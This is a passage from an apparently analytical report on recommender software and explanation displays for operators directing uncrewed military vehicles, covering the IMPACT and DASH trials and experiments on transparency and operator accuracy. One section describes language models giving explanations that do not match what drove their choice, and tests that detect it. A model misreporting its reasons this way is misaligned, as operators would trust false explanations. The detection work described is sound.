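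The workload result is also hard to interpret because operators dropped some tasks. Each mission had 35 tasks in an hour, or one every 103 seconds. If mission completeness means the share of tasks finished, then at 92 per cent operators left almost three tasks unfinished per mission. Dropping three routine patrol checks during an attack is sensible, but the operator's workload rating then reflects only the tasks she kept. A commander would need to know which tasks operators dropped, and whether a smaller fleet or a second operator would have let them finish everything.

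The live trials used an experienced operator, so they showed what the station can do after practice but not how quickly a new operator would learn to use it. The experts who watched could judge whether the tactics made sense, but had to infer how much effort the work took.

Six of the seven experts thought the concept had "great value" for future operations with uncrewed vehicles. Six thought it could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could shorten responses to new events. These were informed predictions from people who had spent a week with an unfinished system. One expert who saw great value in the concept also wrote that operators would need more practice to build proficiency and trust. Pongracic and colleagues suggest that trust varied because the system was immature or because the experts did not fully understand it. A design change might fix the first problem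 and training the second, but the published results do not show how much each affected trust.

A drawing illustrates the hope of reducing staff by contrasting four people for one machine with one person for ten or more. Taken literally, this would be at least a 40-fold change in the ratio of people to machines. The trials did not test that change, and Pongracic and colleagues do not report how many people launched, recovered and maintained the six real vehicles.

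The evaluation plan covers response times, weapon accuracy, usability, trust and much else, but not how operators responded to good and bad recommendations, including how often they accepted a wrong one. For a study of recommenders, this is the most important omission. The recommender was also only one of 22 components, so even a large improvement over another station would not have shown that the recommender's advice caused it.

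### The US Air Force sprints of 2025

The US Air Force's 2025 trials tested software that makes recommendations for battle management in general, such as which weapon to use against a target or where to move aircraft. They did not test one person commanding uncrewed vehicles, but they are relevant because the software proposes options and a person decides, and because they compared people with and without software, which the Allied IMPACT trials did not.

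The Air Force calls the trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each of the second and third sprints, six industry teams and one military team built software tools. During DASH 2, which lasted two weeks in the summer of 2025, developers watched crews work without help and then designed tools to match a weapon system to an already identified target. In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom tested tools that produced complete courses of action.

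The published claims come from three accounts. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* covers DASH 2. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an interview about DASH 2 with Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the sprints. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's results for DASH 3.

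| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the software | Under 10 seconds; about 8 according to Claude | Under a minute |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many from software; 10 against 3 according to Claude | No comparison given |
| Quality of options | Software "on par" with people | 97% valid for the best software, 48% for people |

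The large advantage in speed is believable, since software can calculate fuel and routes far faster than people can. But the times don't include checking and correcting the software's output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. Someone then had to find and fix the rest. If the software takes one minute and a person spends another five checking and correcting the result, the job takes six minutes, which is still about three times as fast as 19 minutes, but much less than the 19-fold gain implied by the raw times.

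The reported option counts for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Ten options is a little over three times as many as three, not 30 times as many. The Department of War also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The counts may describe different tools or stages of the sprint. Options beyond the first few help only if they are good and something sorts them, because no crew can review 300 plans for one target.

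### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

In DASH 3, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team, the best software solutions were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, while 48 per cent of the options that people produced met that standard.

The 97 per cent describes the best software, but the 48 per cent appears to describe people in general. Choosing the best of several tools after the test also exaggerates how good it is. If seven tools each produce valid options 85 per cent of the time, and judges examine 30 options from each, the highest of the seven scores will average about 93 per cent by chance, even though the tools are equally good. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or to retest the best tool on new problems.

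How to interpret the figures also depends on what counted as a valid option. Forty-eight per cent is surprisingly low for trained people. If most of their invalid options contained fuel or timing errors, software would have an obvious advantage, and a simple calculator might have removed much of the difference. The software's success would be more remarkable if people had instead misunderstood the commander's aim. If the judges applied the same rules that the developers had built into the tools, the tools could score well even where those rules were wrong.

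Henley does not explain who judged the options, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which options came from software. Neither official account gives the number of options judged or refers readers to a full description of the methods. Without these details, the 97 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how reliable such a recommender would be in use.

Even a sound measure of valid options would not show whether decisions improved, because a crew usually carries out one plan and discards the rest. If a crew writes three options and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being valid, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is valid, but the crew might not choose it. The published figures do not show whether people using the software accept its valid options and reject the others.

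There is even less evidence on workload. The Department of War reports that Air Force researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, but gives no results.

### Reports of bad recommendations

Claude's criticism of the software appeared during DASH 3 but concerned DASH 2. He said the extra options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He blamed this partly on the two-week schedule, saying it left too little time to build in checks.

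According to the Department of War's account of DASH 2, a single change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90, so the higher figure is a projection. At 70 per cent validity, a tool that offers 300 options for a problem would include 90 invalid ones.

The War Zone calls these failures hallucinations in its headline, a word usually used for things a language model invents. The cloud example is better described as a missing criterion, as when a planner ignores noise. A missing criterion can be harder for an operator to catch. She might spot an invented airfield because it is not on her map, but every detail shown in a plan that ignores cloud can be correct.

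Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations applies to DASH 3, so it does not contradict Claude. Henley defines hallucinations broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which should include some of the invalid options that even the best software produced. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, so his statement is less reassuring than it sounds.

DASH 3 was also a weak test of whether developers had fixed the problem with cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that responds correctly to a closed airfield may still choose a sensor that cannot see through cloud.

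### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Navy launched the American programme closest to Allied IMPACT on 13 January 2026. The DIU's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million for software that would let people direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle by voice, text or touch. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest consists of increasingly difficult sprints, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next.

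Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the group, wanted commanders to state their intended effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the person must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

Software that converts a spoken order into vehicle movements is closer to IMPACT's plays than to a full task recommender. It could later suggest orders too, but the launch announcement does not list that as a requirement.

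The organisers did not publish a list of the companies they chose to compete. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources, identified one of the chosen teams from a document. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, would provide the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones. OpenAI's model would translate spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to two of the sources. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement "cursory" and said that partners had included its open-source model in their bids. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported, also from unnamed sources, that SpaceX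 and its subsidiary xAI were competing.

Limiting a language model to translating orders keeps it from controlling weapons, but a mistranslated order can still make the whole mission go wrong.

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, describes an evaluation of whether operators could assign tasks to different vehicles, manage them and understand what they were doing. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced operators' workload and could integrate a range of vehicles.

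The announcement names no winning company or product. In it, Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer of the department's office for uncrewed systems, says the team is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". Neither account of the announcement gives a workload score, the number of operators or vehicles, or the equipment the evaluators used for comparison. The evaluators have examined the goal of reducing workload, but the department has not yet published their findings and says it will publish results when the challenge ends.

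The department is delivering vehicles before those results are available. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Strasiser's office supplied US forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels in 2026. Commanders may therefore have large mixed fleets before anyone outside the programme can judge how well one person can direct them.

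### Combining field trials with experiments

Field trials can reveal problems that an experiment's designers did not think to include. In a laboratory task, the designer's criteria determine the best option. If the designer forgets cloud, a recommendation that ignores it counts as correct, and participants who reject it lose marks. An experienced officer reviewing the same recommendation can notice that the weapon will not work in cloud. Real equipment also creates work that simulations tend to leave out. At Fort Campbell, swarm commanders had to deal with system failures and protect a safety crew.

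Field trials usually lack enough repetition to measure an effect. Allied IMPACT's results illustrate the difficulty with only seven operators. If the spread of 28.3 seconds describes differences between people, an experiment with seven people on Allied IMPACT and another seven on a different station would need a true difference in response time of about 45 seconds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment would probably miss a 20-second gain, which could matter a good deal when guarding a perimeter fence.

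Having each person use both stations would help, but no live exercise can repeat an event exactly. The wind changes, a battery fails, or the person playing the smuggler takes another route. To get round this, researchers could record events in a live exercise with a logging tool such as DARRT, rebuild them in simulation, and give each operator similar events with and without recommendations. Officers who had not seen the software's proposals could decide in advance which responses were acceptable.

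The researchers could also replace some good recommendations with bad ones and count how many each operator catches. They should run this test in simulation, because a deliberately bad recommendation in a live exercise could send a real vehicle into someone's path.

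## What should an explanation of a recommendation contain, and how is it produced?

An operator can catch a bad recommendation only if she already knows something that contradicts it or the display gives her something to check. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) described the SAT model, a guide to what the display should contain, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They wrote it for the US Army Research Laboratory and used IMPACT as one of their examples.

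The SAT model builds on Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, understanding and projection. Endsley's levels describe what an operator knows about the situation, while the three SAT levels describe what the display shows her about the software. Level 1 covers the software's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, and level 3 covers its predictions and their uncertainty.

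Endsley's levels build on each other, but an operator can sometimes skip a SAT level. During an attack, she may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and can leave the reasoning for later.

Chen and colleagues argue that a good display should make the operator trust an unreliable recommender less, so they do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. They expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, because she has to read it, and they called for experiments to measure how much.

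### What the operator would read

In the earlier example, two vehicles could inspect the north fence. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for fuel and 0.2 for concealment, vehicle 2 scored 0.72 and vehicle 1 scored 0.67, so the planner recommended vehicle 2. The table shows invented display text for that recommendation.

| Part of the display | Text |
|---|---|
| Level 1: state, goal and action | Send vehicle 2 to inspect the north fence. It is on patrol and working normally. |
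| Level 2: reasons and constraints | Vehicle 2 uses less fuel than vehicle 1 and is harder to see. Vehicle 1 would arrive sooner. Speed counts for 50%, fuel for 30% and concealment for 20%. |
| Level 3: predicted outcome | Arrives in 8 minutes. Can watch the fence for 25 minutes before it has to return. |
| Uncertainty | Arrival could take 7 to 11 minutes. The wind report is 40 minutes old. |

Uncertainty has its own row because a display can easily show a predicted arrival time without showing how wrong it could be. Uncertainty is also the hardest part to present well. Raising the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks like a small gain, but it cuts the risk of failure from 5 to 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of single probabilities, although they found the evidence on the best format unclear. In one air traffic control experiment they cite,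 showing uncertainty with colours and symbols helped people more than showing a probability, but adding projected flight paths did not help significantly more.

They also advise military designers to state the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss. But stating the chance of success also influences the decision, because people then tend to prefer the safer option. An operator might therefore choose differently between the same two plans depending on the wording.

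Pictures can replace some of the text. Chen and colleagues relay a general proposal for displays used to supervise several vehicles, in which the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons and those poorly equipped for the task are faded. A nearby vehicle with the wrong camera would appear large but faint, so the operator could quickly see why the software had not recommended it. For IMPACT, they suggest instead using larger icons for vehicles whose capabilities better suit the plan.

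### Why this vehicle and not that one?

*Transparency* in this sense is information that the display shows continuously. An *explanation* answers a question, such as why the recommender chose vehicle 2. The same facts can serve both purposes, but continuous information always takes up space and attention, while an explanation on request takes up neither until the operator thinks to ask for it.

Her question usually has an alternative in it. She can see that vehicle 1 would arrive sooner, so she wants to know why the planner didn't choose it. A *contrastive* explanation compares the two and leaves out everything they have in common. With a weighted score, the planner can find the answer by subtracting one vehicle's scores from the other's:

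| Criterion | Vehicle 2's score minus vehicle 1's | Weight | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Fuel | +0.4 | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| Concealment | +0.4 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| Overall | | | +0.05 |

The display could then read: "Vehicle 1 would arrive six minutes sooner, but vehicle 2's advantages in fuel and concealment slightly outweigh this." The operator can tell from "slightly" that, by the planner's own estimate, she would lose little by overruling it.

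A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have to be different, such as the priorities, for the recommendation to change. As worked out earlier, the two vehicles tie at a speed weight of 4/7 (about 0.571), so the weight has to rise from 0.5 by a little more than 0.07. With weights of 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17, for example, vehicle 1 wins by 0.707 to 0.701.

A change in the facts could also alter the recommendation. The speed score falls by 0.05 for each minute of travel and has a weight of 0.5, so each minute of delay lowers vehicle 2's total score by 0.025. A two-minute delay would eliminate its lead. If vehicle 1's arrival time stays the same, the planner should therefore switch to vehicle 1 once vehicle 2 needs more than ten minutes to arrive.

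That is probably the most useful thing to tell this operator. The display predicts an arrival in 7 to 11 minutes, which could be past the ten-minute mark, and bases this on an old wind report. She now knows that a fresh wind report could change the recommendation and that a small error in the fuel estimate probably would not. A planner can generate many counterfactuals, and it should favour those the operator can check or that are reasonably likely to happen.

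### Recovering reasons from a planner

A constraint-based planner rejects some vehicles before it scores any. If it records which rule removed each one, it can answer most questions directly: "Vehicle 3 does not have enough fuel to return." Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff also link an agent's explanations to its developers' written requirements. An operator who knows which requirement a rule came from can better judge whether the rule applies today.

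The reason is harder to find when several rules together leave no solution. Suppose smoke is rising from a fuel depot and the operator wants a vehicle with a thermal camera there within five minutes. The vehicle must stay clear of the runway, and the harbour patrol must remain in place. The planner cannot meet all four conditions. An explanation that lists all four would be accurate but would not help the operator much.

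The planner can narrow down the conditions that prevent a solution by removing one at a time and trying again. There is still no solution after it removes the camera condition and then the harbour patrol, so it leaves both out. Removing either the runway rule or the deadline produces a solution, so it puts each one back. The explanation uses the two remaining conditions: "No vehicle can reach the depot within five minutes without crossing the runway."

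This gives the operator a clear choice, but extending the deadline may not be enough. The camera condition could also conflict with the harbour patrol if the only thermal camera is on the patrol boat's aircraft. The planner should therefore test a proposed change against all the conditions before offering it to her.

The same approach can answer "why not vehicle 1?" The planner solves the problem again with the added condition that it must use vehicle 1. It will either find a rule that vehicle 1 breaks or produce a plan with a lower score, which it can compare with the original.

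For both constraints and weighted scores, these reasons come from the calculation that produced the recommendation, but they can still leave out something the operator needs. For example, the subtraction in the table starts from speed scores and omits how minutes were converted into them, and a different conversion could reverse the result.

### Recovering reasons from a learned policy

A neural network trained by trial and error has no list of rules or criteria to draw an explanation from. It might output a value of 2.6 for turning left and 2.1 for turning right, but these values don't explain to an operator why the aircraft should turn left.

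Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built a second model to produce the explanation. People first draw a graph of what affects what. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots allows a player to have more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. Each arrow that depends on an action is labelled with that action. While the network trains, the software records what happens after each action and uses these records to estimate the strength of each effect.

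To answer a "why" question, the software follows the arrows from the action to the goal. The full chain could be long, so it reports only the immediate effect and the final goal. For a "why not" question, it also works out the conditions under which the other action would have been better, and reports the differences. In one example, someone asks why the software player did not build barracks, and the answer is that more supply depots would help it destroy more units and buildings. It had one depot, and three would have been better according to the model.

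Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the software player, and three of the groups could ask why it did or didn't take an action. All four groups then watched eight new clips and predicted what the player would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

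| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal, simpler version | 10.90 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation or a list of variables. Predictions made with the detailed version did not differ significantly from those of any other group, so the extra detail brought no visible benefit. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with the software more before they trust it, or that the software may have been an untrustworthy player.

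The Australian Research Council and the University of Melbourne funded that work, and Australia's defence department funded a closely related project led by Tim Miller, one of the paper's authors. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes a model that extracts an AI system's decision process and presents it to military commanders. In a series of experiments, people allocating resources with the help of a planning agent performed better and trusted the agent more when they received explanations. The university's summary gives no scores or numbers of participants, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The defence department then funded three more years of research on complex maritime scenarios.

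The trust results may differ because people in the defence-funded experiments used the agent's help to do a job, while those in the StarCraft experiment only watched. Higher trust is desirable only if it was warranted, which the summary does not establish.

An important weakness of this kind of causal model is that it describes how actions affect the world but not how the network chooses between them. Madumal and colleagues tested how well the causal model matched the network by using it to predict the network's next action. The predictions were right up to 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57 per cent in a simulated walking task, whose continuous movements the model could not represent well. A model that wrongly predicts the network's actions this often cannot reliably explain the network's choices.

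People also have to supply the graph. If nobody draws an arrow from an aircraft's distance to the noise that a smuggler hears, no explanation will mention noise. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a newer method that learns a model of the environment alongside the policy and uses it to estimate which features matter. On two simple control tasks, its explanations varied 82 per cent less than randomly generated ones, but random explanations are a weak baseline, and stability does not show that an explanation is correct.

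### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these reasons into clear sentences, but it can also write equally clear sentences that have little to do with how the system reached its recommendation. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the recommendation.

Suppose a planner chooses vehicle 2 and a language model has to explain the choice to the operator. If the language model is given only the result, it has to guess the reasons. It might write that vehicle 2 was chosen for its better camera, when the planner does not use camera quality in its calculation. The operator could confirm that the camera is better, but she would wrongly conclude that the planner compares cameras, and might rely on it to do so the next time the camera matters.

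Giving the language model the planner's scores and weights reduces this risk. The software can then compare every number and criterion in the explanation with the planner's records and reject a sentence that mentions cameras. A simpler solution is to put the recorded values into prewritten sentences, as Madumal and colleagues did. These explanations are less fluent, but they contain nothing invented by a language model.

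A faithful explanation is harder to get when the language model made the choice itself. Its training rewards text that resembles human writing or that people rate highly, and people like explanations that sound sensible. This training doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons match the computation inside the network. For example, the model might tend to choose whichever vehicle is listed first, then cite that vehicle's low fuel use as the reason.

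Testers can look for this by changing one thing at a time. They could give the model 100 fence alarms twice, listing the vehicles in a different order the second time. Suppose its choice changes in 20 cases and none of its explanations include the order. The testers also need to repeat the original alarms unchanged, because language models can give different answers to identical requests. If 5 of the 100 choices change in that repeat, the order probably accounts for about 15 of the 20. In those cases, the explanations left out something that affected the choice.

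They can also change a factor that the explanation does mention. If the stated reason for choosing vehicle 2 is its low fuel use, a large enough increase in fuel use should make the model choose another vehicle. In the weighted-score example, lowering vehicle 2's fuel score from 0.8 to 0.7 would still leave it ahead by 0.02, even though fuel counted towards the result. Lowering the score to 0.6 would put vehicle 1 ahead by 0.01. A tester who tried only the smaller change might wrongly conclude that fuel was irrelevant.

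Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers can cut this text short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer rarely changes, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it. None of these tests can prove that an explanation is complete, since the tester may not think to change the factor that mattered.

### Three ways to present the reasons

*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between recovering a model's reasons, turning them into an explanation, and designing the interface that presents it. A faithful explanation can still fail at the last stage if the operator doesn't see it in time or can't find the part she needs.

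Allied IMPACT mostly gives explanations when the operator asks for them. Its Narrative component combines a computer-generated human presenter with a map and a panel that changes to suit the explanation. According to Pongracic and colleagues, the content it provides on demand includes explanations of recommendations and plans, vehicle status reports, and sources of information. The operator can therefore ask why the station suggests searching a cove, and then which intelligence report the suggestion is based on.

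This keeps the main display clear and lets the operator look at the map while she listens. But a 40-word explanation takes 16 seconds at 150 words a minute, and she cannot skim it for the important part. She also has to suspect a problem before she asks about it. Pongracic and colleagues do not report a separate test of the component, so its effect on operators is unknown.

The German Aerospace Center's design for fighter cockpits always shows a summary and keeps the details one click away. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, worked with military pilots to arrange the properties of a mission plan in five layers:

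| Layer | Content | When the pilot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the whole mission | Always |
| 2 | Compliance with objectives, and level of risk | Always |
| 3 | Tasks, timing, use of resources, and risks to different aircraft | Always, as icons |
| 4 | Functions such as flight and weapon performance | On request |
| 5 | Parts such as engines and hydraulics | On request |

The icons are light grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. In one example, a missile system appears near an airfield that eight uncrewed aircraft are about to attack. The icons for tasks and for the risk to the uncrewed aircraft turn red, and the planner offers two new plans. The pilot can compare their summaries side by side, then see on the map and a timeline which aircraft would attack which target and when.

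A pilot can take in a few coloured icons much faster than a list of scores, but the layers show more about what each plan is expected to achieve than about why the planner recommends it. The overall success figure at the top also needs explaining. In one illustration it is 40 per cent, above figures of 60 per cent for compliance with objectives and 80 per cent for risk. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall figure as the sum of the two below it, but 60 and 80 do not add up to 40. Averaging 60 with 20 (100 minus the risk) would give 40, though they do not state this formula. A pilot who reads 40 per cent as the probability of success could be badly misled if it is an average of two ratings.

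Fighter pilots had not yet evaluated the finished design when Ernst and colleagues published it. Earlier simulator studies found that airline and drone pilots could use displays of this kind to identify faults accurately. But those displays showed the condition of a system, and assessing that is a different task from judging a future plan.

The third design shows explanations without waiting for a request. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied a display for people supervising several small search drones. The drones change their behavior on their own, for example by flying lower in mist or following someone they have detected, and the display explains each change.

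Agrawal and Cleland-Huang first used a box that gave the reason for each change and details such as the new speed and altitude. When 26 students reviewed recordings of this version, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then put a short message beside each drone on the map, pairing an event with a response, such as "mist detected" and "flying lower". They showed the larger box only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low, and added video frames to it so that people could check what the drone had detected.

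Seventy-eight online workers and seven people with drone experience tested the new version. Each online worker watched one of five recordings, while the people with drone experience watched all five. Two of the recordings contained two simultaneous events, one real and one that a drone had wrongly reported. Among the online workers, 64 per cent were aware of both events with the short messages, compared with 48 per cent with the detailed boxes. Workload was about the same, with median scores of 86 and 84.5.

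This is weak evidence for shorter explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report no significance test. If about 16 people watched each recording, the standard error of the difference would be about 17 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. The participants' comments are more convincing because novices and experts described the same difficulty. One expert had time to read about only one of the drones.

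### Detail that hides the alert

In all these designs, an operator needs details to discover that a recommendation is wrong, but studying them can make her miss something more urgent. For example, she has to look at the video to find out that a drone has misclassified a ball as a person, and while she looks, she may miss a message that another drone is about to crash.

Showing details only when the software is unsure can leave operators without evidence when it is confidently wrong, which is when they most need it. In the recording with short messages, a drone reported nonexistent mist with high confidence, so the display left out the box that would have helped people check. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much to show, so that a report of a person would come with more evidence than a report of a change in the weather.

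More detail can sometimes help. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people who saw the adjustments behind each score were faster and found the work less demanding than those who saw only the scores. But participants had a minute for each choice and nothing else to watch. The same detail could distract an operator when several alarms sound at once.

Designers can partly avoid the conflict by separating alerts from reasons. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) distinguishes a software agent's ability to show people the status of its tasks from its ability to flag states that need their attention. A drone's failed return to base is one such state. When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang marked such a failure with a blinking icon and a request for manual control, six of the seven experts noticed it.

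A short explanation of the reasons can be more useful if the designer selects information that the operator can check. "Vehicle 1 is better if vehicle 2 needs more than ten minutes; wind report 40 minutes old" takes a few seconds to read and points to the most likely error. It would not help the operator find a criterion that the planner lacks. The display could also say "Compared on speed, fuel and concealment", so that an operator with a patrol hiding near the fence might notice that noise is missing.

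## Do explanations help operators tell good recommendations from bad ones?

A useful explanation should lead an operator to accept more good recommendations and reject more bad ones. Most experiments with uncrewed vehicles test this with a choice between two plans. The software recommends plan A and offers plan B as a backup. A is usually better, but the experimenters make B better in some missions. They count how often participants accept A when A is better (*correct acceptance*) and how often participants choose B when B is better (*correct rejection*).

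Researchers need both the correct acceptance rate and the correct rejection rate, because an operator who approves every plan without reading it scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

### When an operator improves on the software

Suppose the recommender is right in a share *r* of missions, which is its reliability. The operator accepts a share *a* of its good recommendations and rejects a share *b* of its bad ones. The share of missions in which she makes the right choice is then:

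joint accuracy = ra + (1 − r)b

The table shows the result for an operator who accepts 90 per cent of good recommendations and rejects half of the bad ones, so *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5.

| Reliability | Accuracy if she accepts everything | Accuracy if she reviews each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

An operator who rejects half of the bad recommendations and a tenth of the good ones can improve or worsen results, depending on the recommender's reliability. At a reliability of 0.75, 100 missions include 25 bad recommendations. On average she catches 12.5 of them and wrongly rejects 7.5 of the 75 good ones, for a net gain of five missions. At 0.95, she catches only 2.5 of the five bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 9.5 of the 95 good ones, for a net loss of seven.

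Review therefore raises accuracy only if she catches more bad recommendations than she wrongly rejects good ones:

(1 − r)b > r(1 − a)

This operator's decisions to accept or reject recommendations improve accuracy only if the software is right less than five times as often as it is wrong, which means a reliability below about 83 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability, even an operator who caught every mistake would lower accuracy if she also rejected more than about 5 per cent of the good recommendations.

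The formula weights all errors equally. If accepting a bad plan could kill someone and rejecting a good one only wastes fuel, review may be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. In the 95 per cent case, review is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The values of *a* and *b* can also vary for the same operator. If she rarely meets a bad recommendation, she may check less, and *b* would then fall as reliability rises. To be useful for accuracy, the recommender also needs to help her make better decisions than she would alone.

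### Better judgement or more agreement

An explanation can raise correct acceptance simply by making people more agreeable. To separate this from better judgement, researchers use *sensitivity*, written *d′*, which measures how well someone distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones:

d′ = z(a) − z(1 − b)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. The operator in the example has a *d′* of 1.28. Another operator who accepts 95 per cent of good recommendations but rejects only 36 per cent of bad ones has almost the same *d′*. She agrees with the software more often but is no better at telling when it is right. A second measure, *c*, is more negative the stronger an operator's tendency to agree.

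### Two experiments with IMPACT displays

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested displays adapted from the IMPACT station. Participants directed a team of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and received plans A and B for each mission. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display showed only the basic plan. Another added the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, and the last also showed uncertainty about the outcome. For example, participants might read that fog could affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount.

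The recommender was right in five of the eight missions in each block. It was wrong in the others because it lacked information, such as a change in the commander's intent or a new intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages, so they could discover the mistakes by comparing the messages with the plan.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research laboratory, reports that people accepted 87 per cent of good recommendations when they saw the reasons for them, 11 points more than when they saw only the plan. Adding uncertainty to the display raised this to 89 per cent, which was not a significant change. People also rejected significantly more bad recommendations when they saw reasons, and rejected the most when the display included uncertainty.

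Mercado and colleagues found that trust and perceived usability rose with the amount of information, while workload and response time did not increase. Bhaskara notes, however, that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty.

The low reliability made it easy for participants to improve on the software. By the formula, someone who accepted 87 per cent of good recommendations had to catch only 22 per cent of the bad ones to do better than accepting every recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that reasons helped people judge recommendations from a poor recommender, but it cannot show that reasons would help when the recommender is right 19 times in 20. Its estimates for individuals are also imprecise, because each person saw only three bad recommendations per display.

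*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 53 students, tested what predictions and uncertainty information add when people already see the reasons for a recommendation. The base-defence task was similar, and the recommender was again right five times in eight. All three displays gave reasons. One added predicted outcomes, and another added both predicted outcomes and a description of the software's uncertainty. In one mission, this description was that the length of a search was uncertain and that the software had assumed it would be short.

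People accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones significantly more often with the fullest display than with reasons alone. Workload did not differ, but people took longer to respond with the fullest display and rated it the least usable. They trusted the software's suggestions most when they saw predictions without uncertainty, but trusted its analysis most with the fullest display.

People therefore made their best decisions with the display they liked least, the one that included a statement of uncertainty. A designer who chose a display by user preference would have removed that statement. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with displays based on the same SAT model, also found that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further.

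### Seeing how the software scored each vehicle

The largest of these experiments come from University of Western Australia researchers working with Australia's defence laboratory. Their task is much the same as the one Gegoff and colleagues used. Participants adjust two vehicles' scores for conditions such as rain on each one's path, then choose between the vehicles.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission, and learned after every choice whether it was right. The recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, a sparse display showed only how much weight the software gave each criterion. In the other half, a full display also graphed each vehicle's scores, the conditions the software had included and the amount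 it had added or subtracted for each condition.

The table gives the averages. The last row applies the joint-accuracy formula to them.

| Measure | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
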